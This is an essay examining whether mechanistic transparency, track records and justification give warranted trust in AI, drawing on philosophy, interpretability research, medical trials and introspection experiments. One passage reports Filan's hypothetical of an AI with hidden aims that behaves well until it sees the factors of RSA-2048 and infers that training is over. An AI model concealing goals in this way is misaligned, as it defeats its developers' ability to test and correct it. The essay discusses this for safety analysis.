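# Does mechanistic transparency support justified trust in AI systems?

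## What mechanistic transparency and justified trust mean

A system is mechanistically transparent when people can state, step by step, how it turns its inputs into its outputs. A pocket calculator is transparent in this sense, at least to the engineers who designed it. Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in wide use are not. They are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that such a network follows, and its developers can watch it succeed at a task without knowing how. The network is a black box to them, meaning that they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot see or do not understand what happens in between.

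People who worry about this often propose transparency as the remedy, and the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI include it as a requirement. The idea is that a system deserves more trust if we know how it works. Whether that is true depends on what counts as knowing how a system works, and on what trust is.

### Mechanistic transparency and weaker kinds of openness

The definition goes back to *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, a 2018 blog post by Daniel Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Filan wanted tools that translate a trained neural network into something like pseudocode, a readable outline of a program, which developers could understand without running the network. The outline may contain high-level steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", but each of those must break down into simpler steps until the pieces are small enough for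 a person to work out with pen and paper within an hour.

The pseudocode has to be faithful, meaning that replacing every high-level step with its breakdown, all the way down, should produce the original network or one so close that the differences do not matter. It also has to be understandable. Filan's example is an image classifier with 256 layers. "Apply the first 128 layers, then apply the rest" is completely accurate but does not explain how the network classifies images. A useful outline would show edge detectors feeding into detectors for floppy ears and textures, and those combining into a judgement of what the picture contains.

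Several things that are called transparency fail one of these conditions. Published source code is enough for a conventional program, because the code contains the rules. For a neural network, the code describes the training procedure and the arithmetic of the layers but doesn't contain the learned weights, on which the behaviour depends. If a developer also releases the weights, outsiders can run the network and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They can then inspect every multiplication, but a list of a billion multiplications is no more helpful than "apply the first 128 layers".

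A post hoc explanation, by contrast, is easy to read but may not match the process that produced the decision. A separate method generates it afterwards, for instance as a heat map meant to show which parts of a photograph weighed most in the classification. Only a faithful explanation identifies the factors that produced the output, and even a faithful one usually covers a single decision, whereas Filan's pseudocode would cover any input.

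Mechanistic transparency also depends on who has to understand the system. In a later post, *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan asks only that a system be transparent to its developers, so that they can check it before deployment. A critic replied that even a trained computer scientist does not understand a laptop at this level, and doubted that anyone could trace how a laptop loads a website down to the logic gates. Yet humanity as a whole understands laptops. Any large machine may therefore be mechanistically transparent to a group of specialists rather than to one person, with each specialist trusting the others' understanding of their parts.

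### Three grades of system

An invented case shows the range. A hospital wants to know which patients are likely to return within a month of going home.

An explicit-rule system follows decision rules that somebody wrote down in readable form. For example, a points scale might give two points for a hospital stay in the past six months, one for age over 75 and one for living alone, and flag anyone with three or more. A woman of 80 who lives alone and has had no recent stay scores two, so the scale does not flag her. A nurse can work this out in seconds, and can also see that a recent stay would have raised her score to four.

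Or it could use an inspectable model, which a computer learns from data but which stays small or simple enough for a person to follow. Suppose a linear model, fitted to the hospital's records, gives this formula:

risk = 0.02 + 0.08 × (admissions in the past year) + 0.002 × (years over 60) + 0.01 × (number of medicines)

For a patient of 80 with one admission and six medicines, the risk is 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.06, or 20%. The calculation is as open as the points scale, but the figure 0.08 came from the records rather than from a doctor's judgment, and it may reflect some peculiarity of that hospital in those years. Models of this kind also become harder to follow as they grow. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, observe that a decision tree with a thousand nodes, or a linear model with hundreds of variables and their interactions, is arguably no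 easier to interpret than other models. Keeping models small limits their capability, according to *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, because people who insist on following the whole calculation must do without the more powerful algorithms.

The third option is a large neural network that reads the entire patient record, including doctors' notes. Its workings may be partly understandable. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out the internal computations of trained networks, and it has had some clear successes on small ones. IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, describes a program called MIPS that extracts the algorithm from a small trained network and writes it as readable Python code, which is close to what Filan had in mind. The Wikipedia article *Mechanistic interpretability* describes another success from 2021, when a team at the AI company Anthropic worked out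 how a toy language model continues a repeated sequence. One component attaches to each word a record of the word before it. A later component uses these records to find a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and copies it. If "Dr Okafor" appears early in a text, "Okafor" becomes a likely continuation the next time "Dr" appears. Finding this circuit in the hospital's network would explain why it gets names right, but not why it puts a patient's risk at 20%.

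### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what that is. For Annette Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because a friend who fails us can betray us, while a broken alarm clock can only disappoint us. If she is right, nobody strictly speaking trusts a machine. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, quote a philosopher who calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". They add that people nonetheless treat AI systems as things they can trust, and find "I trust the AI" a natural sentence but not "I trust the moon".

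A thinner sense of "trust" avoids this dispute. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, calls it predictive. When we trust that the ice will hold our weight, we rely on it and expect it to hold. Trust in this sense is a willingness to rely on something. Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about it, and trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. The three don't always occur together. A nurse ordered to follow the hospital's score relies on it without necessarily trusting it. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements to a similar degree on the advice of either.

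In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define justified, or "warranted", trust in terms of a contract, which is what the user trusts the system to do. The contract might be accuracy, or equal treatment of two groups of patients, and a system can keep one contract while breaking another. They call a system trustworthy if it is capable of keeping the contract, and trust warranted if that capability causes it. An experimenter could test whether trust is warranted by secretly making the system worse and seeing whether trust falls. If users trust a diagnostic program because its screens look expensive, they will still trust it after it gets worse, so their trust was unwarranted even if the program was originally good.

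Justified trust is a willingness to rely on a system, held for reasons that make it likely that the system will do what the person trusts it to do. Someone with excellent reasons can still be let down, because those reasons don't make the outcome certain.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust rests on the system's reasoning process, as when we trust a doctor because she supports her diagnosis with respectable studies. Extrinsic trust rests on outside tests of behaviour, as when we trust a doctor because she has a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a demanding school.

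Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the model's real process and to have some prior idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like, so an open mechanism is not enough by itself. A lay person can follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialist medical question and still not know whether the branches are sensible. For a user who does have the background, knowledge of the process can be very useful. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that its correct answers cluster in one kind of case, users can rely on it there and ignore it elsewhere, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

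Extrinsic trust amounts to trust in the test, so it depends on the test cases resembling the cases the system will meet in use. A difference between the two is called distribution shift, and a system that has passed every test may fail when it occurs.

### When explanation fosters trust

Ferrario and Loi set a stricter standard for the common claim that explanation fosters trust. They take trust to mean relying on something without checking up on it. On their account, explanation fosters trust if and only if it supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief leads the user to monitor the system less.

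They illustrate the condition with four physicians. The first has used a diagnostic system for years, knows its pattern of errors, has discussed its logic with the engineers, and for those reasons seldom checks it. The second also has good grounds for thinking it useful but checks its output anyway. The third is an enthusiast who checks little because of gossip and a pleasant interface. The fourth is a newcomer who has no view yet and checks everything. Only the first has trust in the full sense.

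Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations often give physicians justified trust in an AI system. Explanations do not measure reliability, which testing establishes independently. And a doctor who studies explanations case by case is monitoring the system, which on their definition is the opposite of trusting it. One can object that developers use explanations to find and repair faults, and that a patient who learns of this has a reason to trust the system. They reply that the reason comes from tests on the repaired system, and that it is a mistake to prefer an explainable model with little testing to an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases. This reply is strong when the opaque model has such a record, but weaker when the system is about to face conditions that nobody has tested.

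They are more hopeful about the trust that patients place in a doctor and a system working together. Suppose a dermatologist and an image classifier disagree about a skin lesion, and a heat map shows that the classification depended on pixels far from the lesion. The dermatologist then has good reason to overrule the classifier. The heat map makes the pair more reliable without improving the classifier itself, and the public can trust the pair because the doctor does not fully trust the classifier.

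### Four grounds for trust

Trust in people and trust in machines rest on much the same grounds, though in different proportions. The most familiar ground is track record, or how often a person or system has been right in past cases with known outcomes. Track record covers most of what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust. Mechanistic transparency supplies another ground, knowledge of the mechanism.

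Accountability can also be a reason to trust someone. Patients know that a careless surgeon may lose her licence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Russell Hardin counts such social constraints, along with past experience, among the reasons for trusting people. When a machine makes an error, the penalty can fall on the manufacturer or the hospital, but not on the machine. This gives them a motive to build and test with care, but it does not change what the machine does with the next patient.

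The remaining ground is similarity to known cases. A patient expects an unfamiliar surgeon to behave roughly as other surgeons do. When judging other people, we usually draw on similarity through folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and character. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Theory of Mind*, an onlooker sees a woman searching her purse and supposes that she wants her phone and thinks it is in there. Many predictions don't even require considering what a person believes or wants. Andrews, Spaulding and Westra (2020), in *Introduction to Folk Psychology*, point out that a diner can predict what a waiter will do from knowing a waiter's role, and that anyone can predict that a driver will stop at a red light.

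Philosophers dispute how people predict what others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* sets out the simulation theory, on which people use their own minds as models. To guess what a friend would do about a missing credit card, I imagine that mine is missing. This is the purest form of reasoning from likeness, and it works only for "beings that reason the way we do". The rival view, described in the encyclopedia's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, is that people apply an unspoken theory of human behaviour. Such a theory concerns beliefs and desires and does not state the steps by which a brain produces an action, so it is not knowledge of a mechanism. We also extend it to a stranger only because we assume that the stranger resembles the people we know, so on either view prediction depends largely on likeness.

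### Two questions

Two questions follow, and they are easy to confuse. The first is whether knowing a system's mechanism is a good reason to trust it, and a better one than our reasons for trusting human judgement. The second is whether people who see the mechanism then rely on the system well.

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Everett and colleagues describe the evidence on whether interpretable systems are trusted more as mixed, but even a clear result would not show whether people rely on them appropriately. Seeing how a system works might help people do so, but it might also feed the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works until someone asks them to explain it. A hospital could have excellent reasons to trust a points scale printed on a card, and its doctors could still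 read the card, feel that they knew better, and overrule it for the wrong patients.

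## Philosophical arguments: what a known mechanism adds to a record of success

Most people trust lifts and aeroplanes without knowing how they work, because these machines seldom fail. A hospital might trust a neural network for the same reason if the network has predicted readmissions accurately for years. Some philosophers and computer scientists think a good record makes knowledge of the mechanism unnecessary. Others reply that a record is evidence only about cases like those already tried, so a doctor with an unusual patient needs more than the record.

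### Reliability without transparency

The case for relying on a record of success draws on reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A woman with good eyesight who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about retinas. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applied the theory to computer simulations. On its account, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

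In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends this "computational reliabilism" to machine learning. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, and nobody has to examine how it works internally. Later evidence can still overturn the justification, which is why *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls the reasons reliability provides "defeasible".

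Reliability in this sense is a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A classifier that guessed right ten times in a row has a perfect record but no such propensity. To find out whether an algorithm has this propensity, we look for what Durán calls reliability indicators. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, sort these into technical performance, scientific practice (for instance, whether the system draws on sound theory and reputable data) and scrutiny by the wider community. Their example of scrutiny is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical literature and data. It picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team then advised caution for those patients. Durán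 and Pozzi think that disputes like this strengthen the case for believing the claims that survive them.

Durán uses a notorious example to contrast his view with transparency. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from other people by their ID photographs. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 means chance. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán argues that someone could identify the features the network used, such as the distance between a man's eyes, and still have no justification for believing that he is a criminal.

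The example is also a problem for a simple appeal to success, since the network's test results were excellent. We reject the network because we know that the shape of a face doesn't make anyone a criminal. Durán can count such background knowledge among his indicators, but it is knowledge of a mechanism, namely how people come to commit crimes. His reliabilism therefore still requires knowledge of some mechanisms, though not of the one inside the network.

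Durán and Pozzi also argue that transparency leads to a regress. Researchers commonly inspect a network with a second program that is supposed to show how the first one works. The second program may be biased or leave out something important, so we need a reason to trust it, and if that reason is a third program, the problem returns. This is a good argument against accepting post hoc explanations at face value, but it doesn't apply to a points scale, which a nurse can read directly. A reliabilist also can't treat the regress as decisive, because reliabilism allows us to trust an inspection method that has proved reliable, whether or not we understand it.

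They admit that reliabilism has problems too. A cancer-detection system can be reliable overall and still miss one patient's tumour, and the theory does not settle whether her doctors should then keep relying on the system. Researchers also seldom have every relevant indicator of reliability, so they may give too much weight to the few they have.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

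The best examples of trust without a known mechanism come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades without being sure why it works. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the further example of paracetamol, whose mechanism researchers still do not fully understand. Following the philosopher Alex London, they say we trust such drugs because of the clinical trials behind them and the institutions that oversee those trials.

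London goes further and argues that medical theories are often less trustworthy than the trial results they are supposed to explain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them had more lung cancer and more deaths. London thinks that if doctors insist on a simple model they can explain over a more accurate black box, patients may die for the sake of an explanation that could be false.

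Some philosophers answer that accuracy in a test is not the same as benefit to patients, because doctors have to act on the output and might treat people better with a slightly less accurate model that they understand. Experiments on reliance can test whether this happens.

When London says that we know little about mechanisms in medicine, he means the mechanisms of disease, not the workings of a program. We know how a points scale adds up its points, but we may not know whether the points suit the patients. His warning does apply to that second question, because a fully transparent rule can rest on a mistaken idea about illness.

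### Running a system and looking inside it

Shen (2022) makes the boldest claim for testing in *Trust in AI*, arguing that the ability to run a system at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. Shen ranks people by their access to a model. At level 0 they don't know that it exists. At level 1 they know about it but can run it only in a limited way, at level 2 they can run it on any input they like, and at level 3 they can also see how it works.

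Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen treats trust as trust that a model will keep a particular contract. A trained model is a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input (counting any random seed as part of the input). Whether it keeps the contract is therefore a fact about its behaviour, and a person who can run it on any data can establish that fact. Shen concludes that level 2 is enough and level 3 is unnecessary.

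Shen uses ordinary software to explain why level 3 insight would not be enough without the ability to run the model. Engineers may trust a very simple program after reading it, but they test complicated ones. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers that a program he had proved correct but had not tried might have bugs.

A patient record with only thirty yes-or-no entries has 2³⁰ possible versions, more than a billion, which is too many to test a model on. Testers therefore take a sample, which is good evidence only if it resembles the cases the contract covers. Shen recognises this and distinguishes estimation, where testers have plenty of cases the contract covers, from inference, where they have to reason from other evidence. Developers of early medical models confused the two when they tested a model on one hospital's data and concluded that it would work at another.

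Shen grants that looking inside a model can help when inference is all we have, especially in finding faults. Suppose an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon that usually appears next to it. Anyone who discovers this can infer that the classifier will probably miss sauce without a spoon and report sauce when there is only a spoon. A tester would find these errors only by thinking to collect such pictures. Finding that a model uses sensible features is weaker evidence that it will succeed, since it can still fail for some other reason.

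Inspection also has drawbacks. An unfaithful explanation is one more thing to distrust, and a weak transparent model may deserve less trust than a strong black box. Shen's argument is therefore convincing for a hospital that can test a model on a large sample of its own patients, but much less convincing for a system whose conditions of use nobody can sample in advance.

### Justifying decisions instead of explaining them

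Babic and colleagues propose replacing the demand for explanation with a demand for justification. They distinguish motivating reasons, which led to a decision, from normative reasons, which make it right. An appeals court works with normative reasons. It asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether the judge made a legal error, not what actually motivated the judge. They argue that we can trust a model we cannot explain if it is reliable and people can give good normative reasons for its decisions.

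A thought experiment about an algorithm that manages a queue for donated organs is meant to show that understanding is not sufficient for trust. The algorithm weighs all the proper factors, but it also lowers a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone can see exactly how it works, and for that reason nobody trusts it. The example counts against the view that openness always raises trust, but it also shows why inspection is useful, since the rule about sports cars might otherwise go unnoticed for years. If the aim is justified trust, inspection succeeds when it reveals a good reason for distrust.

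Savulescu and the philosopher Anantharaman Muralidharan describe how a justifiable system might work. A black box makes a recommendation, and a second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, writes an argument for why the recommendation is correct. The argument can be unrelated to how the black box reached its answer.

Their main example is Dave, a patient with late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably leave him with mouth ulcers and no appetite. In his culture, sharing food is so important that he would see little point in living without it. The system recommends palliative care, but Susan, his doctor, had leaned towards chemotherapy. If the system were merely transparent, she would learn that the recommendation depended partly on Dave's ethnicity, which wouldn't tell her whether it was right for him. An argument about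 how chemotherapy would affect his enjoyment of food would show her what she had overlooked, and she could ask Dave about it.

One objection is that the second model will also write arguments for bad recommendations. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a false premise or a faulty step, which an expert may notice, and that the black box should be reliable anyway. They concede that people sometimes miss such mistakes. If people miss them often enough, a fluent argument for the wrong treatment could do more harm than no argument.

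Their proposal also doesn't fully address trust in the system. A sound argument for giving Dave palliative care is a reason to accept this recommendation, but Susan can't use it to predict how the system will treat her next patient. She can predict that better if she knows the system uses ethnicity as a stand-in for attitudes to food, because it will probably go wrong for a patient from the same community who doesn't much care about food. Moral argument also can't settle whether many outputs are correct. If a system predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month, for example, we need to know how accurate its predictions are.

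### When the next case is unlike the last

A numerical example shows the limits of a record. Suppose the hospital's network makes no serious errors in 3,000 test cases. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests, so to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million clean tests.

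All this assumes that future patients come from the same population as the test cases. If the hospital starts admitting people from another region, or its doctors change how they write notes, the 0.1% figure no longer applies, and another 3,000 tests on cases like the original ones would not change that.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, raise a similar problem for a doctor who consults a language model about a puzzling case. The model may have scored 95% on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. But one model could reach that score by tracking how diseases cause symptoms and another by picking up superficial cues, and she could not tell from the score which kind she has. She could look instead at the model's record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which is what she is trying to find out. They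 conclude that she needs to know about something that stays the same between the old cases and the new one, and that this can only be the process inside the model.

Defenders of track records could partly meet this objection by having testers collect cases that baffled specialists at the time and measure how often the model got them right. The doctor would then have a success rate for puzzling cases in general, even though she could not say which of them resembled hers. That rate would be evidence, and Queloz and Beckmann allow that a benchmark score offers some grounds for trust. Their argument shows that such evidence is coarse and becomes coarser the more unusual the case is.

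Filan, who defined mechanistic transparency, considers a more drastic situation. He wants the developers of a very powerful AI system to be able to tell, before they deploy it, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. They cannot deploy the system to find out. They also cannot simulate everything it will encounter, just as they could not simulate every situation the head of Amazon might face. Once deployed, the system will affect its own circumstances, and other people will look for ways to exploit it.

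Filan adds that the world will eventually contain information that no training environment could. His example is RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody knew when he wrote. A system with hidden aims might behave well until it saw those factors and inferred that training was over. Because no test could include them, he concludes that developers need signs of danger they can find in a system's structure before it runs.

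Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who made the objection about laptops, agreed that studying neural networks is useful but doubted that it would prevent catastrophes in this way. He worried mainly about the amount of work involved. A team at OpenAI had spent years trying to understand a single image classifier, which took far more effort than training it, and he expected the work to grow faster than the size of the network. He thought that even on an optimistic assumption, a fully understood system might cost a hundred times as much as a black box. He added that an advanced system may use concepts that people don't have, and that understanding a system doesn't rule out failures, since programmers leave bugs in code they wrote themselves.

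Shah thought other safeguards more plausible, such as regulation or sets of safety tests that grow as new problems appear. Developers could also start with weak systems and strengthen them slowly, fixing problems along the way. Filan replied that there will always be a first time somebody uses a system of a given power, and new problems may appear suddenly then. Most of Shah's objections concern whether developers can feasibly get such knowledge, and don't rule out that it would be a good reason for trust. But the point about bugs means that even the author of a mechanism can be wrong about what it will do.

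### A sound mechanism has to control the output

Developers may be able to find the part of a network that does a particular job, and check that it does it properly, without understanding the whole network. Queloz and Beckmann describe one such success, in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen. They asked what other symptom to look for, and it suggested visual disturbances. The researchers traced the answer through the network and found that the symptoms activated an internal representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which activated representations of its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia representation, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which fitted its alternative diagnosis.

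This is good evidence that the model used the disease as an intermediate step in reaching its answer. Queloz and Beckmann think it justifies trust only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case, because it traces a single answer and the connections it reveals are specific to their subject. Broader trust would need a more general mechanism, such as the circuit that another model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses for both ordinary sums and counting months. Even a general mechanism may not decide the output, because language models are "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel and the output depends on how they combine. A sound mechanism therefore justifies trust in a particular case only if the case activates it in the right way and it prevails over the others.

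Neither a record of success nor a known mechanism guarantees that a system will perform correctly. A network trained on Manhattan taxi routes made illegal turns when researchers forced it into repeated detours. A later analysis found an accurate street map inside the network, but on unfamiliar journeys it failed to track its position on that map. In other models, researchers found a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is logically valid, alongside mechanisms that respond to whether its content is plausible. When a valid argument has absurd premises, those mechanisms can override the circuit's correct verdict.

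The same complexity makes it risky to infer a fault from an inspection. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total, roughly 92, with a separate calculation that the last digit is 5. Someone who found only the estimate might decide that the model can't add, but the two together give 95. Failing to find a known good circuit at work also doesn't prove that the model is guessing. In GPT-2, an older language model, twenty searches for the circuit behind a task found several that barely overlapped, each sufficient to perform the task. Similarly, in Shen's example of the spoon, finding a spoon detector counts against the classifier only if nothing else in it can recognise the sauce.

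To learn whether a sound mechanism reliably controls a network's behavior, researchers have to run the network on many different inputs and observe its internal activity, so in practice knowledge of the mechanism also depends on testing.

### Two kinds of evidence in medicine

Philosophers of medicine have had a parallel dispute about drugs and diseases. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences normally requires both statistical evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. People with yellow fingers get more lung cancer, but only because smoking causes both, and knowing how cancer develops helps us see this. A plausible mechanism, on the other hand, may have no overall effect because something else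 in the body counteracts it.

Critics of the thesis can point to aspirin, or to Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed in the 1840s that deaths from childbed fever fell sharply when doctors washed their hands. Many of his colleagues rejected the finding, partly because it didn't fit their theories of disease, and women continued to die. Defenders reply that the thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of every detail. This requirement is much weaker than mechanistic transparency.

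The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows that reasoning from a mechanism can mislead badly when nobody has checked the final result. After a heart attack, patients who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress these extra beats, so doctors prescribed them, expecting them to save lives. In the late 1980s the trial tested this, enrolling only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

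The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, as the mechanism predicted, but they probably also set off other, more dangerous rhythms. Researchers who confirm that a circuit in a neural network works as described are in much the same position as doctors who had confirmed that the extra beats were gone. They understand one part of the process, but the outcome may depend on something outside that part.

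CAST shows that a partial mechanism is weak evidence compared with a large trial that measures the outcome we care about. Hospitals can often run such a trial of an AI system, but the developers Filan has in mind cannot, so the useful question for them is how much a fallible inspection is worth when it is the only evidence available.

### What an inspection is worth

Suppose a model has learned either a sound method or a shortcut, and we think the two are equally likely. Both do equally well in every test we can run, but after conditions change, the sound method will be right 95% of the time and the shortcut only 60%. Without further information, we should expect the model to be right 77.5% of the time after the change. More tests of the old kind can't improve this estimate, because both methods would pass them.

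Now suppose researchers can inspect the model, and their inspection passes 90% of sound methods but also mistakenly passes 20% of shortcuts. Of 200 such models, 100 are sound and 100 use shortcuts, so 90 sound models and 20 shortcuts pass. About 82% of the 110 models that pass are therefore sound. The expected accuracy of a model that passes is 0.82 × 95% + 0.18 × 60%, or about 88.6%. The expected accuracy of a model that fails is only about 64%.

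That is a substantial gain, but it depends on how many shortcuts slip through:

| Shortcuts that pass the inspection | Chance that a model which passes is sound | Expected accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% | 88.6% |
| 50% | 64% | 82.5% |
| 80% | 53% | 78.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 77.5% |

In the last row, the inspection passes shortcuts as often as sound methods, so a pass is no evidence that a method is sound. The more worrying case is developers who believe the second row applies when the fourth does. They will expect 88.6% and get 78.5%, which is hardly better than without the inspection. They may also take risks with the model that they would otherwise have avoided.

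Suppose the hospital can instead try the model on 20 of its new patients, and accepts it if it gets at least 16 right. A sound model would pass more than 99% of the time, and one that relies on a shortcut about 5%. A model that passes has an expected accuracy of about 93%, so this trial is better evidence than the inspection. Inspection is most valuable when even a trial this small is impossible, or when a single failure in it would be disastrous.

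Researchers still have to find out how often the inspection errs. They can test it on models whose methods are already known, such as models deliberately trained to use shortcuts, and count the mistakes. But this gives the inspection a track record of its own, which, like any track record, may not carry over to different cases. An inspection method that catches nearly every shortcut in small networks may miss most of them in large ones, and only laboratory tests can show how often real inspection methods fail in this way.

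## Psychological experiments: how well we understand and predict people

A hospital lets a doctor decide which patients can go home without knowing how her brain reaches the decision. It can check her past decisions and hold her to account for bad ones. Beyond that, her colleagues rely on folk psychology. They ask for her reasons, judge whether she is being honest, and expect her to behave much as she has before and as other doctors do. Psychologists have tested all of these habits. If the habits work, they give us a reason to trust people that we lack for neural networks, but if they often fail, people are closer to black boxes than we usually suppose.

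### Reporting our own reasons

A doctor's stated reasons help us predict her next decision only if she acted on them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot say what they acted on. In their best-known experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

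People also reported influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and some copies lacked a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it made the scene more moving. Students whose copies lacked the passage predicted almost the same effect when shown it afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as an onlooker would, by asking what sort of thing usually causes such a choice. On this view, a doctor explaining her own decision uses the same folk psychology that an onlooker would use to explain it.

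Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have been the real cause. A shopper who works from left to right and finds no difference may settle on the last pair she examined, and she would be right to say that its place on the table was not her reason.

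*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. People noticed at once in only 13% of the 354 switched trials, and in no more than 26% even counting suspicions voiced later. In the other trials, people defended a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the face they had rejected had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

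The researchers called this choice blindness, and later studies reported it for tastes, smells and political attitudes. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) presents evidence that many people notice the switch and keep quiet. In its main experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs while a camera measured their pupils. They objected to 56% of the switches. Once they knew about the deception, they identified more than four-fifths of the switches they had not objected to, and their pupils had widened at unreported switches too. The evidence was weaker for faces, which the original study used, because 23 people later identified only 29% of the switches they had not reported. Choice blindness is therefore probably real but less common than it first appeared.

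This is only partly reassuring for anyone who relies on stated reasons. Ten people in the main experiment never objected to a switch, and eight of them admitted afterwards that they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. Most of the ten had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment and played along. Their explanations would have sounded sincere to a listener whether or not they were playing along.

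Better questioning can help people notice that their choice was switched. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated the card trick with 30 students. For one of the switched choices, an interviewer spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked how the student had looked at the faces and compared them, but never why the student had chosen one. Students detected 80% of the switches after such an interview and 33% without one. The interviewers knew which photographs they had switched, so they may have given hints without meaning to. Also, few doctors will ever get half an hour of expert questioning about a single decision.

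*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people do know their own reasons. Several hundred Americans each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards people reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the actual choices. The correlation between the two, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had expected 0.44 for homes.

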